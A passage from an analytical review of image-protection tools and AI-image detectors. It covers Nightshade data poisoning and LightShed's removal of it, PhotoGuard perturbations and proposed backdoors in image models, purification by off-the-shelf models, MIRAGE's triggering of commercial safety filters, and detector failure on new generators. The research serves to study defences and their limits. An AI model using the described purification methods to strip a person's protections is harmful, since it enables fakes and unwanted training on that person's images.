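Their second answer was that a company that detects poisoned pictures and throws them away has stopped training on them, which is what the owners wanted. Nightshade would then work as a "do-not-train" filter. This is a good answer for the people who use Nightshade, but it gives up the larger aim, because the company can go on scraping everyone else's pictures for free and needs to buy a licence only if the discarded pictures are hard to replace.

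The interests of one artist and of the group also differ here. The user guide advises against labelling pictures as "Nightshaded", since trainers would then filter them out. But an artist who only wants to keep her own work out of a model would benefit from that filtering. Without the label, she uses computing time (94 seconds per picture in the original tests) on a deterrent that benefits every other artist as much as her. The deterrent can work without companies knowing which pictures are poisoned, as long as they believe that enough of them are.

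### LightShed

The second answer assumes that the company discards the pictures it detects. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) showed that the company could clean them and use them instead.

LightShed is a neural network trained on pictures altered with public protection tools. It learns to reproduce only the perturbation those tools add, so its output should be almost blank for an unaltered picture but show a pattern for one altered with Nightshade. LightShed then calculates the output's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are, and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It cleans a flagged picture by subtracting the estimated perturbation.

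In tests by Foerster and colleagues, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no unaltered ones. At that rate, about two poisoned pictures in 10,000 would get past it. Poisoning a concept with 5,000 clean pictures takes 100 Nightshade pictures, so people would have to post about 500,000 for enough to get through. The detection rate might be lower on scraped pictures, which have often been resized and compressed, but it could fall a long way before Nightshade became a threat again. A trainer can also tolerate false alarms much better than a platform looking for fakes can, because the trainer loses only one training example out of millions, while the platform may wrongly accuse someone of posting a fake.

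The 99.98% figure is a detection rate and does not measure how much of the perturbation LightShed removes. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively removed the poison from Nightshade pictures and also worked against Glaze and several other tools. The University of Cambridge overstates the result by describing it as the picture's original form, because subtracting an estimate of the perturbation leaves behind whatever the estimate got wrong. However, a trainer only needs a picture that no longer misleads the model. LightShed cannot repair a model that has already learned from poisoned pictures.

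The more pictures are poisoned, the more a company gains from being able to clean them as well as detect them. If poisoned pictures are rare, the company loses almost nothing by discarding them, and their owners get the exclusion they wanted. If half of all illustrations online were poisoned, discarding them would be a real loss, so the company would have a reason to pay for licences, but also a reason to clean the pictures instead. Successful cleaning therefore weakens the deterrent most when poisoning is widespread, which is when the deterrent would otherwise be strongest.

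### Why the perturbations are recognisable

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade, which people can hardly see, are much more orderly than random noise. They broke pictures down into patterns of different scales and directions, from broad shading to fine texture, and compared the altered pictures with the originals. The perturbations mostly strengthened or weakened patterns that ran in the same directions as the picture's own edges and shading, whereas random noise would have spread evenly in all directions.

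This helps to hide Nightshade's changes, but it also makes them predictable. A network trained on thousands of examples of how Nightshade alters edges can estimate how it changed a new one, whereas it could not predict independent random noise in each pixel.

The study was small, using nine pictures to analyze LightShed's internal workings and 42 for the other tests. Its method for finding where the perturbation depended on the picture is also weaker than it appears. Martin and colleagues blacked out one patch of the original at a time and measured the average difference from the protected version. Blacking out a bright patch creates a large difference even without a perturbation, so the resulting maps mostly show where the picture is bright. The comparison of patterns by scale and direction does not have this problem.

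Their detection rates are also easy to misread. The 93.8% they list for Nightshade is lower than the 99.98% in the LightShed paper, but it appears to refer to 45 of 48 artificial composites. To make these, they took noise from a Nightshade picture, masked parts of it, varied its strength and laid it over one unaltered picture. Some of the composites contained very little of the noise. The corresponding rates were 50% for Glaze and 100% for the two tools together, so an artist who uses both, as the user guide allows, shouldn't expect one to hide the other.

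LightShed never flagged a coarse kind of random noise that it had not been trained to find. Such noise would not make a model confuse dogs with cats, but the result suggests that a new protective tool with a different pattern might escape an old detector for a while.

### Why a public tool helps its opponents

LightShed's developers, like the researchers who defeated Fawkes and LowKey, could make their own training examples by running the public tools. They release their code only to researchers who request it, according to the LightShed website, but this offers limited protection now that the method is published.

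Nightshade's makers could restrict access to the program, as they do with the online version of Glaze. That would make examples of poisoned pictures harder to get, but fewer people would poison pictures, and Nightshade depends on many people doing so. A company could still ask one approved user for samples.

It is more promising to vary the perturbation between pictures or users, much as Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr suggested secret randomness for face protection. Martin and colleagues also recommend perturbations that are less predictable and more evenly spread. But every poisoned image of a dog must still push the model towards the same wrong concept, so the pixels would have to vary while their combined effect on the features stayed the same. A detector might then learn to look for that effect. Evenly spread changes would also be harder to hide on smooth backgrounds.

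A trainer may not even need examples from the tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove protective perturbations. Passing hundreds of millions of images through such a model would probably cost much more than running a small detector, so this threatens one artist's portfolio more than a campaign against bulk training.

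### Deterrence without permanence

Shan and colleagues accept that detectors and antidotes for Nightshade may appear, but argue that each new version, or other kind of poison, would add to the trainer's costs. Even a poison that works for only one year can spoil a model trained in that year, and they point out that the company then has few options except going back to an earlier version.

This argument is stronger for Nightshade than for Fawkes. Someone who uses Fawkes to hide her face from a recogniser loses what she wanted as soon as the protection fails. Nightshade is a deterrent, so it has already done some good if it made a company license pictures, or leave them alone, while it lasted. It also doesn't have to stop every company, as long as it changes the decision of one that was close to paying.

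The argument holds only if the makers keep producing new versions, or companies at least expect them to. The project's home page, *Glaze*, still linked to Nightshade in November 2026, but the software updates it announced were all for Glaze. As with Fawkes and Glaze, new versions also don't protect pictures that scrapers already hold. A company that scraped poisoned pictures in 2024 can keep them until it has a good detector, then clean them and train on them. LightShed appeared about a year and a half after Nightshade's release, so the poison delayed such a company, but the artists' pictures may still end up in a model.

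### Effects on commercial models

It is unclear whether Nightshade has measurably damaged any commercial model. Shan and colleagues did not test one. Their experiments show that poisoning can work when researchers control the training data, but not how many poisoned images reach a company's training set or pass the checks there. Download counts don't measure this either, because they include people who never posted a poisoned image, and the images others posted are spread over thousands of subjects.

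Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Nightshade had damaged a model. A model may draw a dog badly for many reasons, and companies seldom publish their training data. Zhao's complaint that nobody can prove a picture was used in training also applies to poisoned pictures. A company could check its own data, but would have little reason to announce that it had found poisoned pictures.

Nightshade could also deter scraping without damaging any model, if the fear of damage led companies to change how they obtain pictures. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, predicted in 2023 that tools like Nightshade would make AI companies think twice. MIT Technology Review asked Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI that year how they might respond, but none replied, according to a forum copy of its article, *New data poisoning tool lets artists fight back*. Better evidence of deterrence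 would be a company that bought licences or began honouring opt-outs and gave poisoning as a reason.

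## PhotoGuard: protected photographs and later image models

PhotoGuard, which researchers at MIT published in February 2023, was meant to make it harder for individuals to fake photos, whereas Nightshade is meant to make scraping more expensive for companies. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) accept that nobody can prevent such fakes entirely, because a skilled person can still make one in Photoshop. Image models had removed the need for skill, and the researchers wanted to restore some of the difficulty for photos that people had altered with PhotoGuard before posting.

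### Two ways to spoil an edit

PhotoGuard has a cheap version and a costly one. Salman and colleagues computed both for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight latent diffusion model. The cheap version makes the encoder treat the photo like a plain grey picture:

minimise |E(x + d) − E(g)|², while the size of d ≤ e

Here x is the photo, d the perturbation, E the encoder and g the grey picture. The limit e was 16 on the scale from 0 to 255.

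The denoiser still receives the text prompt, so an edit can partly succeed. In one example, the researchers started with a photo of two men watching tennis and asked for a wedding. Even with the cheap protection in place, the model drew two men in wedding suits, with some visible flaws. The costly version is designed to spoil the response to the prompt as well:

minimise |f(x + d) − g|², while the size of d ≤ e

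Here f is the whole editing process, from the encoder to the finished picture, so the search is for a perturbation that makes the edited picture come out grey. Finding one means tracing each pixel's effect through every denoising step. This needed more memory than the researchers' largest graphics card had, so they traced the effect through only a few steps. In the tennis example, the edit produced no wedding suits.

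They then made 60 edits and measured how closely each edit of a protected photo resembled the same edit of the original. One measure was PSNR, in decibels, where a drop of three means about twice the squared error. Edits of photos with random noise of the same strength scored 19.2, compared with 14.9 for the version of the protection that takes less computation and 13.6 for the version that takes more.

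Real misuse would be harder for PhotoGuard to prevent than the edits in this test. Different starting noise gives a different edit. For each photo, the researchers found starting noise that produced a convincing edit of the original, then reused it on the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but someone misusing a photo can try many starting noises on the protected copy and keep the best result. If each attempt had a 10% chance of giving a usable fake, 20 attempts would produce at least one 88% of the time.

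### What the costly version buys

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, timed both versions on a fast graphics card. The faster version took 8.4 seconds per photo and the slower one took 311 seconds. An album of 50 photos would therefore take 7 minutes with the faster version and more than 4 hours with the slower one.

They also compared how well the two versions worked, at a limit of 8. Protection counted as successful if the edit ignored the instruction or came out badly damaged, with two AI models as judges. The costly version needs a sample instruction when it computes the perturbation, so Gu and colleagues tested it with that instruction and with five others:

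| Editor | Instruction | Success, cheap version | Success, costly version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | the sample | 58% | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | others | 67% | 64% |
| InstructPix2Pix | the sample | 83% | 83% |
| InstructPix2Pix | others | 82% | 81% |

The version that needs more computing time did better only on Stable Diffusion 3, and only when the misuser's instruction matched the owner's guess. An owner cannot know the instruction in advance, so the extra computing time gave no practical benefit in these tests. The tests may understate how well both versions work, because the search ran for 20 steps instead of the original 200. However, the main results don't include a failure rate for unprotected photos. InstructPix2Pix is an older editor that may fail fairly often anyway, so some of its 83% failure rate may not be due to protection.

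### Asking developers to maintain protections

Salman and colleagues did not expect people to protect their own photos indefinitely. They acknowledged that cropping, rotating or filtering a photo might disable the perturbation, but thought known techniques could fix this. They saw no purely technical way to protect photos against future models, since no perturbation transfers perfectly from one model to another.

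The PhotoGuard paper proposed making the companies that build image models responsible for protecting photos. A developer would offer a service that lets people and platforms protect photos against its own models, and would guarantee that the protection also works on later ones. To do this, the developer would plant the old perturbations in each new model as backdoors, which are patterns that a model has learned to respond to in a fixed way, in this case by producing a spoiled edit.

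The proposal directly addresses the second-mover problem that made Fawkes fail. A face-recognition company benefits when a newer model defeats the cloak, but under the proposal, the developer of the newer model would also have issued the protection and promised to honour it.

But a developer has only a weak reason to make that promise. It might avoid some scandals and lawsuits, but it would have to test every new model against years of old perturbations and explain to paying customers why they cannot edit their own protected portraits. A rival that ignored the scheme would win those customers. Salman and colleagues seem to have expected this, since they write that policy should encourage or "compel" developers to cooperate.

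PhotoGuard's creators did not test the backdoors, and planting them might not be easy. PhotoGuard computes a different perturbation for every photo, so a new model would have to learn a family of patterns. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a single perturbation that works on many photos and takes almost no computation per picture. A developer could more easily plant a backdoor for one fixed pattern, but a misuser could also more easily estimate and subtract it, much as LightShed does with Nightshade's perturbations.

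Open-weight models are the harder problem. Unlike a filter on a company's server, a backdoor sits in the model's parameters, so it still works on a private computer. However, anyone who has the parameters can train them further and might remove the backdoor. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) weakened six existing protections by retraining only an editor's encoder, which took about an hour on one consumer graphics card. That experiment involved ordinary perturbations, and a planted backdoor might be harder to remove. A misuser could also keep using an old model or choose one from a developer outside the scheme.

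Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, propose another form of cooperation, for online services that fine-tune a model on a customer's photos. The protected photo carries a perturbation and a hidden message. Purifying the photo damages the message, and the service then refuses to fine-tune on the photo. In tests with photos of 100 people, this stopped every attempt that involved purification.

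The service's check cannot distinguish a photo that never had a message from one whose message somebody destroyed. The service would therefore have to refuse every unmarked photo of a person, including most of its customers' own, or accept them all, including purified ones. Li and colleagues leave out models that run on a misuser's own device, which they do not consider the service provider's responsibility.

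It is unclear whether any developer has adopted the 2023 proposal. Zhao and colleagues gave photos protected for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to five newer editors, including ones from OpenAI and Google, and all five edited them normally. PhotoGuard's original perturbations evidently do not work on these editors. But under the proposal each developer would be responsible only for its own models, and none of the five is a version of Stable Diffusion, so the test does not show whether any developer has adopted it. Zhao and colleagues, like the developers of other recent protections, assume that a photo's owner gets no help from whoever built the editor.

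### One reconstruction, any number of edits

The main experiment in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* tests image protection when the misuser's model differs from the one the owner expected. Zhao and colleagues used 2,100 editing tasks on pictures of celebrities, objects and animals. They protected the pictures with six methods, including the version of PhotoGuard that needs less computation, and computed every perturbation for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

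They edited the pictures with that model and with Stable Diffusion 2.0. They also tried reconstructing each picture before editing it, using an editor of a different design whose denoiser is a transformer. The table shows, in decibels, how closely the edits resembled edits of the unprotected originals. A lower figure means the protection disrupted the edit more.

| Protection | Edited with 1.5 | Edited with 2.0 | Reconstructed, then edited with 1.5 |
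|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 14.20 | 17.52 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 14.18 | 17.87 |
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 15.09 | 18.53 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 15.66 | 19.14 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 15.32 | 19.32 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 13.87 | 19.35 |
| None | – | – | 19.58 |

Switching to version 2.0 hardly helped someone trying to misuse a protected photograph. Zhao and colleagues see a weakness in how protections transfer between versions and point to DiffusionGuard, but its score rose by only 0.08 decibels, which means slightly less disruption. By the same measure, four of the other five protections disrupted the newer version slightly more. The two versions are closely related, so this is weak evidence about how the protections would perform against unrelated editors.

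Reconstruction made a much larger difference. The reconstructing model builds a new picture from the content it detects in the old one. A pattern computed for another kind of model has little influence on it, so most of the pattern is lost. Reconstruction also changes unprotected pictures a little, so the last row of the table is the realistic upper limit. Measured against that limit, AdvPaint lost 96% of its effect in decibels and PhotoGuard lost 58%.

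PhotoGuard was therefore the most resistant of the six, but its changes to the picture were among the most visible. The researchers used a strength limit of 16, which they describe as about the most that anyone would realistically accept. At that limit, protected photos were visibly marked and partly resisted reconstruction. Halving the limit made the changes less noticeable but removed 94% of PhotoGuard's effect, leaving the photos with hardly any resistance.

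Failed transfer is worse for the owner here than in face recognition. If a cloak doesn't work on one recogniser, it stays in the photo and may still work on another. But an image model that the perturbation doesn't affect produces a new file without it, which the misuser can then give to any editor, including the one the owner protected against.

The reconstructed copies were also good enough for fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of 19 subjects and counted how many of the generated pictures showed the right kind of subject. The share was 24% when the training pictures were protected by PhotoGuard and 61% after reconstruction, about the same as the 59% for training pictures that had never been protected.

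Perturbations could also disrupt a newer editor. When the researchers recomputed PhotoGuard and two other protections for Step1X-Edit, which uses a transformer, its edits came out badly distorted. Reconstructing the pictures with another transformer-based model then removed much of the effect. So the protection depended on a match between the model it was computed for and the model later used on the picture, whatever their design, and the owner has no way to ensure that match.

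The test on five newer editors is the closest to ordinary misuse, but it is also the least rigorous because its evidence is a set of examples, such as a kitten moved indoors, with no success rates.

### General-purpose models as purifiers

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues tested whether a misuser needs a special tool to remove the protection from a picture. They gave protected pictures to five ordinary image models, four open and one commercial model from OpenAI, with a short request to clean them up. They did not adapt any of the models to the protection.

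Their eight case studies cover six schemes, and PhotoGuard is not among them. Only two of the six disrupt a generator: UnGANable, which protects portraits against face editing, and Mist, which protects art against imitation. The other four leave a mark for somebody to read later. The results for three of the schemes show how the open models compared:

| Model used for cleaning | Faces identifiable again, UnGANable | Marks still detected, PRC | Marks still detected, SIREN |
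|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63% | 88% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 26% | 0.1% |
| FLUX | 76% | 26% | 2% |

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models remove more protection. The newer models all beat Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest, but their ranking among themselves is less clear. Stable Diffusion 3 restored more faces than XL, which is three times its size. XL erased both kinds of mark more thoroughly than FLUX but also changed the pictures more. The commercial model was tested only on the hardest remaining images. It raised the share of identifiable faces by less than a percentage point, to 78.6%, but cut detection of the PRC mark from 26% to 6%.

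UnGANable was also weak to begin with, since ordinary blurring restored 63% of the faces, as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

The researchers compared how well a general-purpose model and INSIGHT, a specialised removal method, removed Mist's protection from 19 pictures in the style of Van Gogh. They fine-tuned a model on the cleaned pictures and asked a classifier to name the style of its output. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three choices for 75% of pictures after general-purpose cleaning, 48% after INSIGHT and 1% with no cleaning. He was its first choice for at most 4%. The comparison has no figure for unprotected paintings, so it is hard to say how much of the style came back.

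Two user studies tested whether the cleaned pictures were still useful to a misuser. In both, participants compared pairs of cat pictures generated by a model that had learned from a few examples. In the larger study, 15 people compared 100 pairs. Each pair had one cat learned from unprotected pictures and one learned from pictures protected with Mist, which the researchers had either left alone or cleaned in one of four ways. Participants judged that the cats learned from OpenAI's cleaned pictures fitted the description better than those learned from unprotected pictures in more than 80% of cases. In the smaller study, six people compared 40 pairs. They judged that the cats from OpenAI's cleaning fitted the description better than those from two specialised methods, one of them LightShed, in 87% to 100% of pairs.

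These studies are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Participants apparently saw no significant difference between cats generated by models trained on unprotected pictures and cats generated by models trained on Mist-protected pictures with the protection still in place. If the protection did little visible harm, the study is little evidence about how well it can be removed. A model that tidies a picture may also make a cat look more like a typical cat, which helps in this test but might not help with a portrait, which has to remain a likeness of one particular person.

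Cleaning works for much the same reason as image restoration did against Glaze, but the misuser needs to know much less now than in 2023. PhotoGuard was supposed to make fakes harder to make, yet many protections can now be removed with a single request to a model that the misuser may already be using.

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build a protection that would survive cleaning. They put a cleaning model inside UnGANable's search, so that each round accounted for the cleaning. Of 17 pictures whose protection they had previously removed, only three stayed protected this time. The search stopped improving after about four rounds. A similar attempt with SIREN failed completely.

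A test on seventeen pictures with one cleaning model is too small to show that the approach is hopeless. Yao and colleagues had more success when they tested face protections against blur, compression and other simple processing while designing them. But a cleaning model redraws the picture, which makes it much harder to calculate which protective changes will survive.

### When protection makes an edit follow the prompt

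Most of these tests check whether the edit of a protected photo differs from the edit of the original. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) argues that this overlooks whether the edit followed the prompt. For example, two fakes of a woman on a beach can show different waves and both be convincing.

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues directly measured how well edited images match the prompt. They protected more than 8,000 photos with PhotoGuard and wrote two new captions for each, one similar to the original caption and one unrelated. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then edited the protected and unprotected photos to fit the new captions, from five random starts. In further tests, they asked for a change of artistic style. They used two automatic scores to measure how well each picture fit the text. The table shows how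 often the protected version scored at least as well as the unprotected one.

| Protection | Edit | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | similar caption | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard | unrelated caption | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard | new style | 78% | 68% |
| Mist | new style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze | new style | 54% | 57% |

If protection made no difference, the figures would be about 50%. Mist's and Glaze's are not far above that, while PhotoGuard's are higher, especially for style changes. The percentages measure how often the match improved, not by how much, so many of the improvements may be tiny.

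Tang and colleagues attribute this to how diffusion models work. The denoiser replaces noisy parts of a picture with new content, guided by the text prompt. A perturbation adds noise, so the model replaces more of the photo and the prompt has more influence on the result.

They conclude that protection can give misusers better edits. For portraits, that is only partly right. A model that replaces more of the photo may also replace the face, and a perfect beach scene with a stranger in it does not harm the woman who posted the photo. Salman and colleagues expected the model to still follow the prompt when a photo was protected with the version of PhotoGuard that needs less computation. The two scores measure only how well the edit fits the text, so they can't show whether the person was still recognisable. The finding is more worrying for paintings, because someone who wants to restyle one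 has less need of an exact likeness.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in their experiment on Step1X-Edit. Edits of protected pictures matched the instruction slightly better than edits of unprotected ones (scores of 20.6 to 21.3, against 20.4) but were badly distorted in other ways. In the 2023 tests, by contrast, the version of PhotoGuard that takes more computation weakened the match with the prompt, as its designers intended.

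Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, report a clearer case of protection backfiring, although it concerns fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model on celebrity faces protected with AdvDM, the similarity between its output and the real people was 0.76, compared with 0.69 for unprotected photos. With another fine-tuning technique, AdvDM lowered the similarity slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. One bad result in two does not show that protection usually backfires, but the owner of the photos would have no way of noticing if it did.

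### Protections built for newer editors

*SPIN* is designed to provide the benefit of PhotoGuard's slower version in less computing time. It runs only the beginning of an edit, then predicts the finished result in one step. It does this for four slightly different continuations and searches for a perturbation that pushes all four predictions away from the edit of the original photo. Using several continuations makes the protection less dependent on one instruction.

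It takes 16 seconds per photo. With instructions that were new to the software, it succeeded on 85% of edits with Stable Diffusion 3 and 91% with InstructPix2Pix, better than any of the nine older methods in the comparison. However, Gu and colleagues computed the perturbations for the same two editors they tested. Their main results don't cover unfamiliar editors or purification, the two conditions that most weakened earlier protections.

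Researchers have known for years that image protection can fail against editing models it wasn't designed for. *EditShield* (2023), which introduced an early protection against editing models that follow instructions, acknowledged that its method had limits against online editing platforms. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) still calls this loss of protection across models a key challenge.

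*MIRAGE*, which makes a commercial editor's safety filter reject an innocent photo, has had the most realistic test. In June 2026, its developers submitted 100 pictures from a standard collection of editing tasks and 48 full-length photos of people to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. For comparison, they protected the same pictures with PhotoGuard and three other methods. PhotoGuard and two of the others, including the one from *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, had been computed for a recent open-weight editor. These three spoiled that editor's output but gave very little protection on the commercial services. MIRAGE stopped almost every edit on GPT-Image-2 and close to 90% on the other two services.

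Blurring, compressing or shrinking the photos did not weaken MIRAGE's protection. Among simple edits, a square crop like those used by social networks weakened it most, lowering GPT-Image's refusal rate to 72%. Misusers could get around the protection more often by running their own models. GPT-Image refused only 56% of photos that had first been purified with an open-weight editor. A method that directly targeted the perturbation lowered the refusal rate for Gemini and Grok to 12.5%, but it damaged the photos so much that an AI judge no longer classified them as showing the same person.

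MIRAGE uses a company's filter without the company's agreement, so it lacks the guarantee that Salman and colleagues wanted. Its success rate on Grok changed markedly between early and mid-June, possibly because of an unannounced update. MIRAGE's developers expect companies to tolerate some false refusals, since the legal risk of a harmful picture outweighs the loss of a harmless edit. That is probably true while few people use the method, but if millions of ordinary holiday photos triggered refusals, a company would have a strong reason to retrain the filter.

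The perturbation may also cause problems for the photo's owner. It makes a portrait resemble sexually explicit material to automated systems, which was chosen because commercial filters are strict about it. A social network that screens uploads in a similar way might remove the photo or restrict the poster's account. The researchers did not test this.

### One usable photo is enough

Even a protection with a high success rate leaves gaps when somebody has many photos online, and a misuser needs only one photo on which it fails. Suppose a woman has posted 50 photos, and the protection has an independent 95% chance of working on each. The chance that it works on all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. On average, it will fail on two or three.

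| Success rate per photo | All of 10 photos hold | All of 50 photos hold |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To be 95% sure that the protection holds on all 50 photos, she would need a tool that fails on about one photo in a thousand. None of the protections in these studies is nearly that reliable against an editor it was not designed for.

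Failures are probably not independent, because photos protected with the same tool will tend to hold or fail together against a particular editor. In the extreme case, there would be a 95% chance that all 50 hold and a 5% chance that all 50 fail. The true chance that all 50 hold is between 8% and 95%. If a friend has posted an unprotected photo that would serve the misuser just as well, the chance of preventing misuse drops to zero.

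Protection against fine-tuning can work even when some pictures are unprotected, because a model learns from many pictures at once. In its developers' tests, Glaze still worked well when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected. Editing uses a single photo, so protection depends on that photo alone.

A misuser still has to find a photo whose protection fails. If failures are independent and each photo gets one attempt, they would need to try 14 photos for a better than even chance of success. Someone who tries a single picture on impulse would fail 95% of the time, which is a real benefit if most misuse is of that kind. The protection would hardly hinder someone who runs the whole album through an editor automatically. It is most useful to people with very few pictures online, such as a teacher whose only public photo is the portrait on the school's website.

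## AI-image detectors when new generators appear

A detector can examine any suspect picture, including one based on a photo that nobody protected. But its developers, like PhotoGuard's, can only prepare it for the generators that exist when they build it, and people then use it on pictures from later generators.

### What a detector learns

A detector learns whatever separates the real pictures in its training set from the generated ones, which is often a trace of how particular generators build their pictures. Detectors find these traces in different ways. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, describe a small detector called MAFDNet that filters out much of a picture's visible content. For example, it subtracts the average of each pixel's surroundings from that pixel, which leaves mostly fine texture, where a generator's processing can cause irregularities. Other detectors pass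 the whole picture through a large general-purpose vision model, such as CLIP, and train a small classifier on the features. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* describes another method, which uses a diffusion model to turn the picture into noise and then rebuild it. A picture that came from a similar model tends to change little, while a photograph loses detail.

A generator that works differently may not leave the traces a detector relies on. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector from BitMind, the company they work for, on 21 generators. Its AUC was at least 99.9% on 18 of them but only 85.6% on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly, without the decoder that most current models use. Miyachi and Uys suspect that the detector relies partly on traces of that decoder, but it also easily recognised images from two GANs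 that lack one.

*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* shows what can happen when a generator is replaced by its successor. The researchers trained five detectors on human art and on pictures from two older diffusion models, one of them Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then tested the detectors on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses a transformer. To keep the subjects similar, they had software describe real paintings and gave those descriptions to the generator. The best detector, which used CLIP, had these results:

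| Measure | Older generators | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures caught | 99.7% | 56.8% |
| Human art wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AUC | 99.99% | 96.6% |

The detector still gave most of the new fakes higher scores than human art, so its AUC stayed high. But the new fakes scored lower than those from older generators, and 43% fell below the threshold that had worked for the older ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but an operator would need labelled pictures from the new generator to choose one reliably, and these may not be available when it comes out. Nobody had disguised the fakes, so someone could evade this detector nearly half the time just by using a newer model.

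### Fifteen published detectors on 26 recent generators

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a dataset of real and fake media that circulated online in 2024. According to Miyachi and Uys, the best open-source detector that the dataset's creators tested on the images without further training had an AUC of 56%. The best commercial detector reached 90%. Those fakes are now at least two years old, and newer tests are harder.

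AIGI-26, published in November 2026, contains 126,600 images from 26 generators, all versions from 2025 or 2026, and an equal number of real images of similar subjects. Ding and colleagues first tested the released versions of 15 published detectors on it. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%. AIDE, SAFE and BSF labelled almost every image as real, so they caught at most 0.2% of the fakes but were still correct about half the time.

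Adjusting the threshold would not have made the detectors perform well. Average precision, which like AUC does not depend on a threshold, was at most 59.2% for any of the 15, compared with 50% for guessing. Even recent detectors did poorly, including four that came out in 2026. Ding and colleagues point to outdated training data. Many of the released versions were apparently trained on fakes from just two generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which date from 2018 and 2022.

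The researchers then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection, including about 240 fakes from each generator, and tested them on the rest. They also tested the retrained detectors on DailyBench, a separate collection of images from seven generators.

| Detector | Fakes caught, as published | Fakes caught, retrained | Real images flagged, retrained | Fakes caught on DailyBench | Real images flagged on DailyBench |
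|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.1% | 88.2% | 13.9% | 83.9% | 79.3% |
| BSF | 0.1% | 75.8% | 63.5% | 61.8% | 62.6% |
| CNND | 9.4% | 86.6% | 16.9% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| LTD | 3.7% | 97.8% | 23.6% | 94.0% | 90.1% |
| MAFDNet | new design | 87.3% | 10.3% | 65.3% | 25.7% |

After training on a few hundred pictures from each new generator, MAFDNet, the researchers' own detector, was the most accurate, at 88.5%. CNND, a design from 2020, rose from 52.8% to 84.8%, so the training was enough to make an older design useful again, at least on this collection. BSF gained much less and reached only 56.1%.

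The retrained detectors did much worse on other collections. MAFDNet's accuracy fell to 69.8% on DailyBench and 68.3% on Treasure-37, which has images from 37 generators, though it was still the most accurate detector on both. New generators can't explain the whole fall, because at least three of DailyBench's seven generators, including GPT-Image-2, had also supplied training images. Most of the detectors in the table still caught most of DailyBench's fakes, but they flagged far more of its real images as fake. LTD, which had missed almost every fake before retraining, now labelled nearly everything as fake.

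The researchers may have contributed to this by cropping and resizing the real images to match the generators' output sizes. A retrained detector could learn that signs of resizing mean "real", which would help on AIGI-26 but mislead it elsewhere. Ding and colleagues did not test this. Whatever the cause, a platform that retrains a detector also needs real photos like the ones its users post.

### How published detectors compare across 291 generators

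In February 2026, Ren, Zhou and colleagues published a broader test, *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*. They ran 23 released versions of 16 detectors, without retraining them or adjusting their thresholds, on 12 collections that together cover 291 generators. Four of the ten authors give addresses at ScamAI, a company that sells its own detector, but the test covers only publicly available detectors.

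The best detector, Community-Forensics, averaged 75.0% accuracy across the collections (78.0% in one of the paper's tables, which leaves out two of the detector's versions). The worst, CNNSpot, averaged 37.5%. CNNSpot is another name for CNND, the design that reached 84.8% after Ding and colleagues retrained it, so its low score reflects the version its users downloaded more than what the design can do.

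Average accuracy across all detectors fell from about 79% on images from 2020 and 2021 generators to 38% on images from 2024 generators. Individual detectors' accuracy also varied widely between image collections. SAFE, for example, was right 99.8% of the time on one collection and 3.2% on another. A buyer who chose the best detector in one test could therefore get one of the worst for the images on their own platform.

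Ren and colleagues conclude that training data matters more than a detector's design. Their best evidence comes from three versions of the detector AIDE, which had the same design but were trained on different images. Accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points between the versions on a collection of images from 46 generators, many of them recent. However, results for another detector, DRCT, show that design can also matter a great deal. Replacing its underlying vision model lowered its average accuracy by about 20 points, while training it on Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of 1.4 changed it by 0.3 points. Those two generators are closely related, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of more varied training data.

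### Stronger detectors

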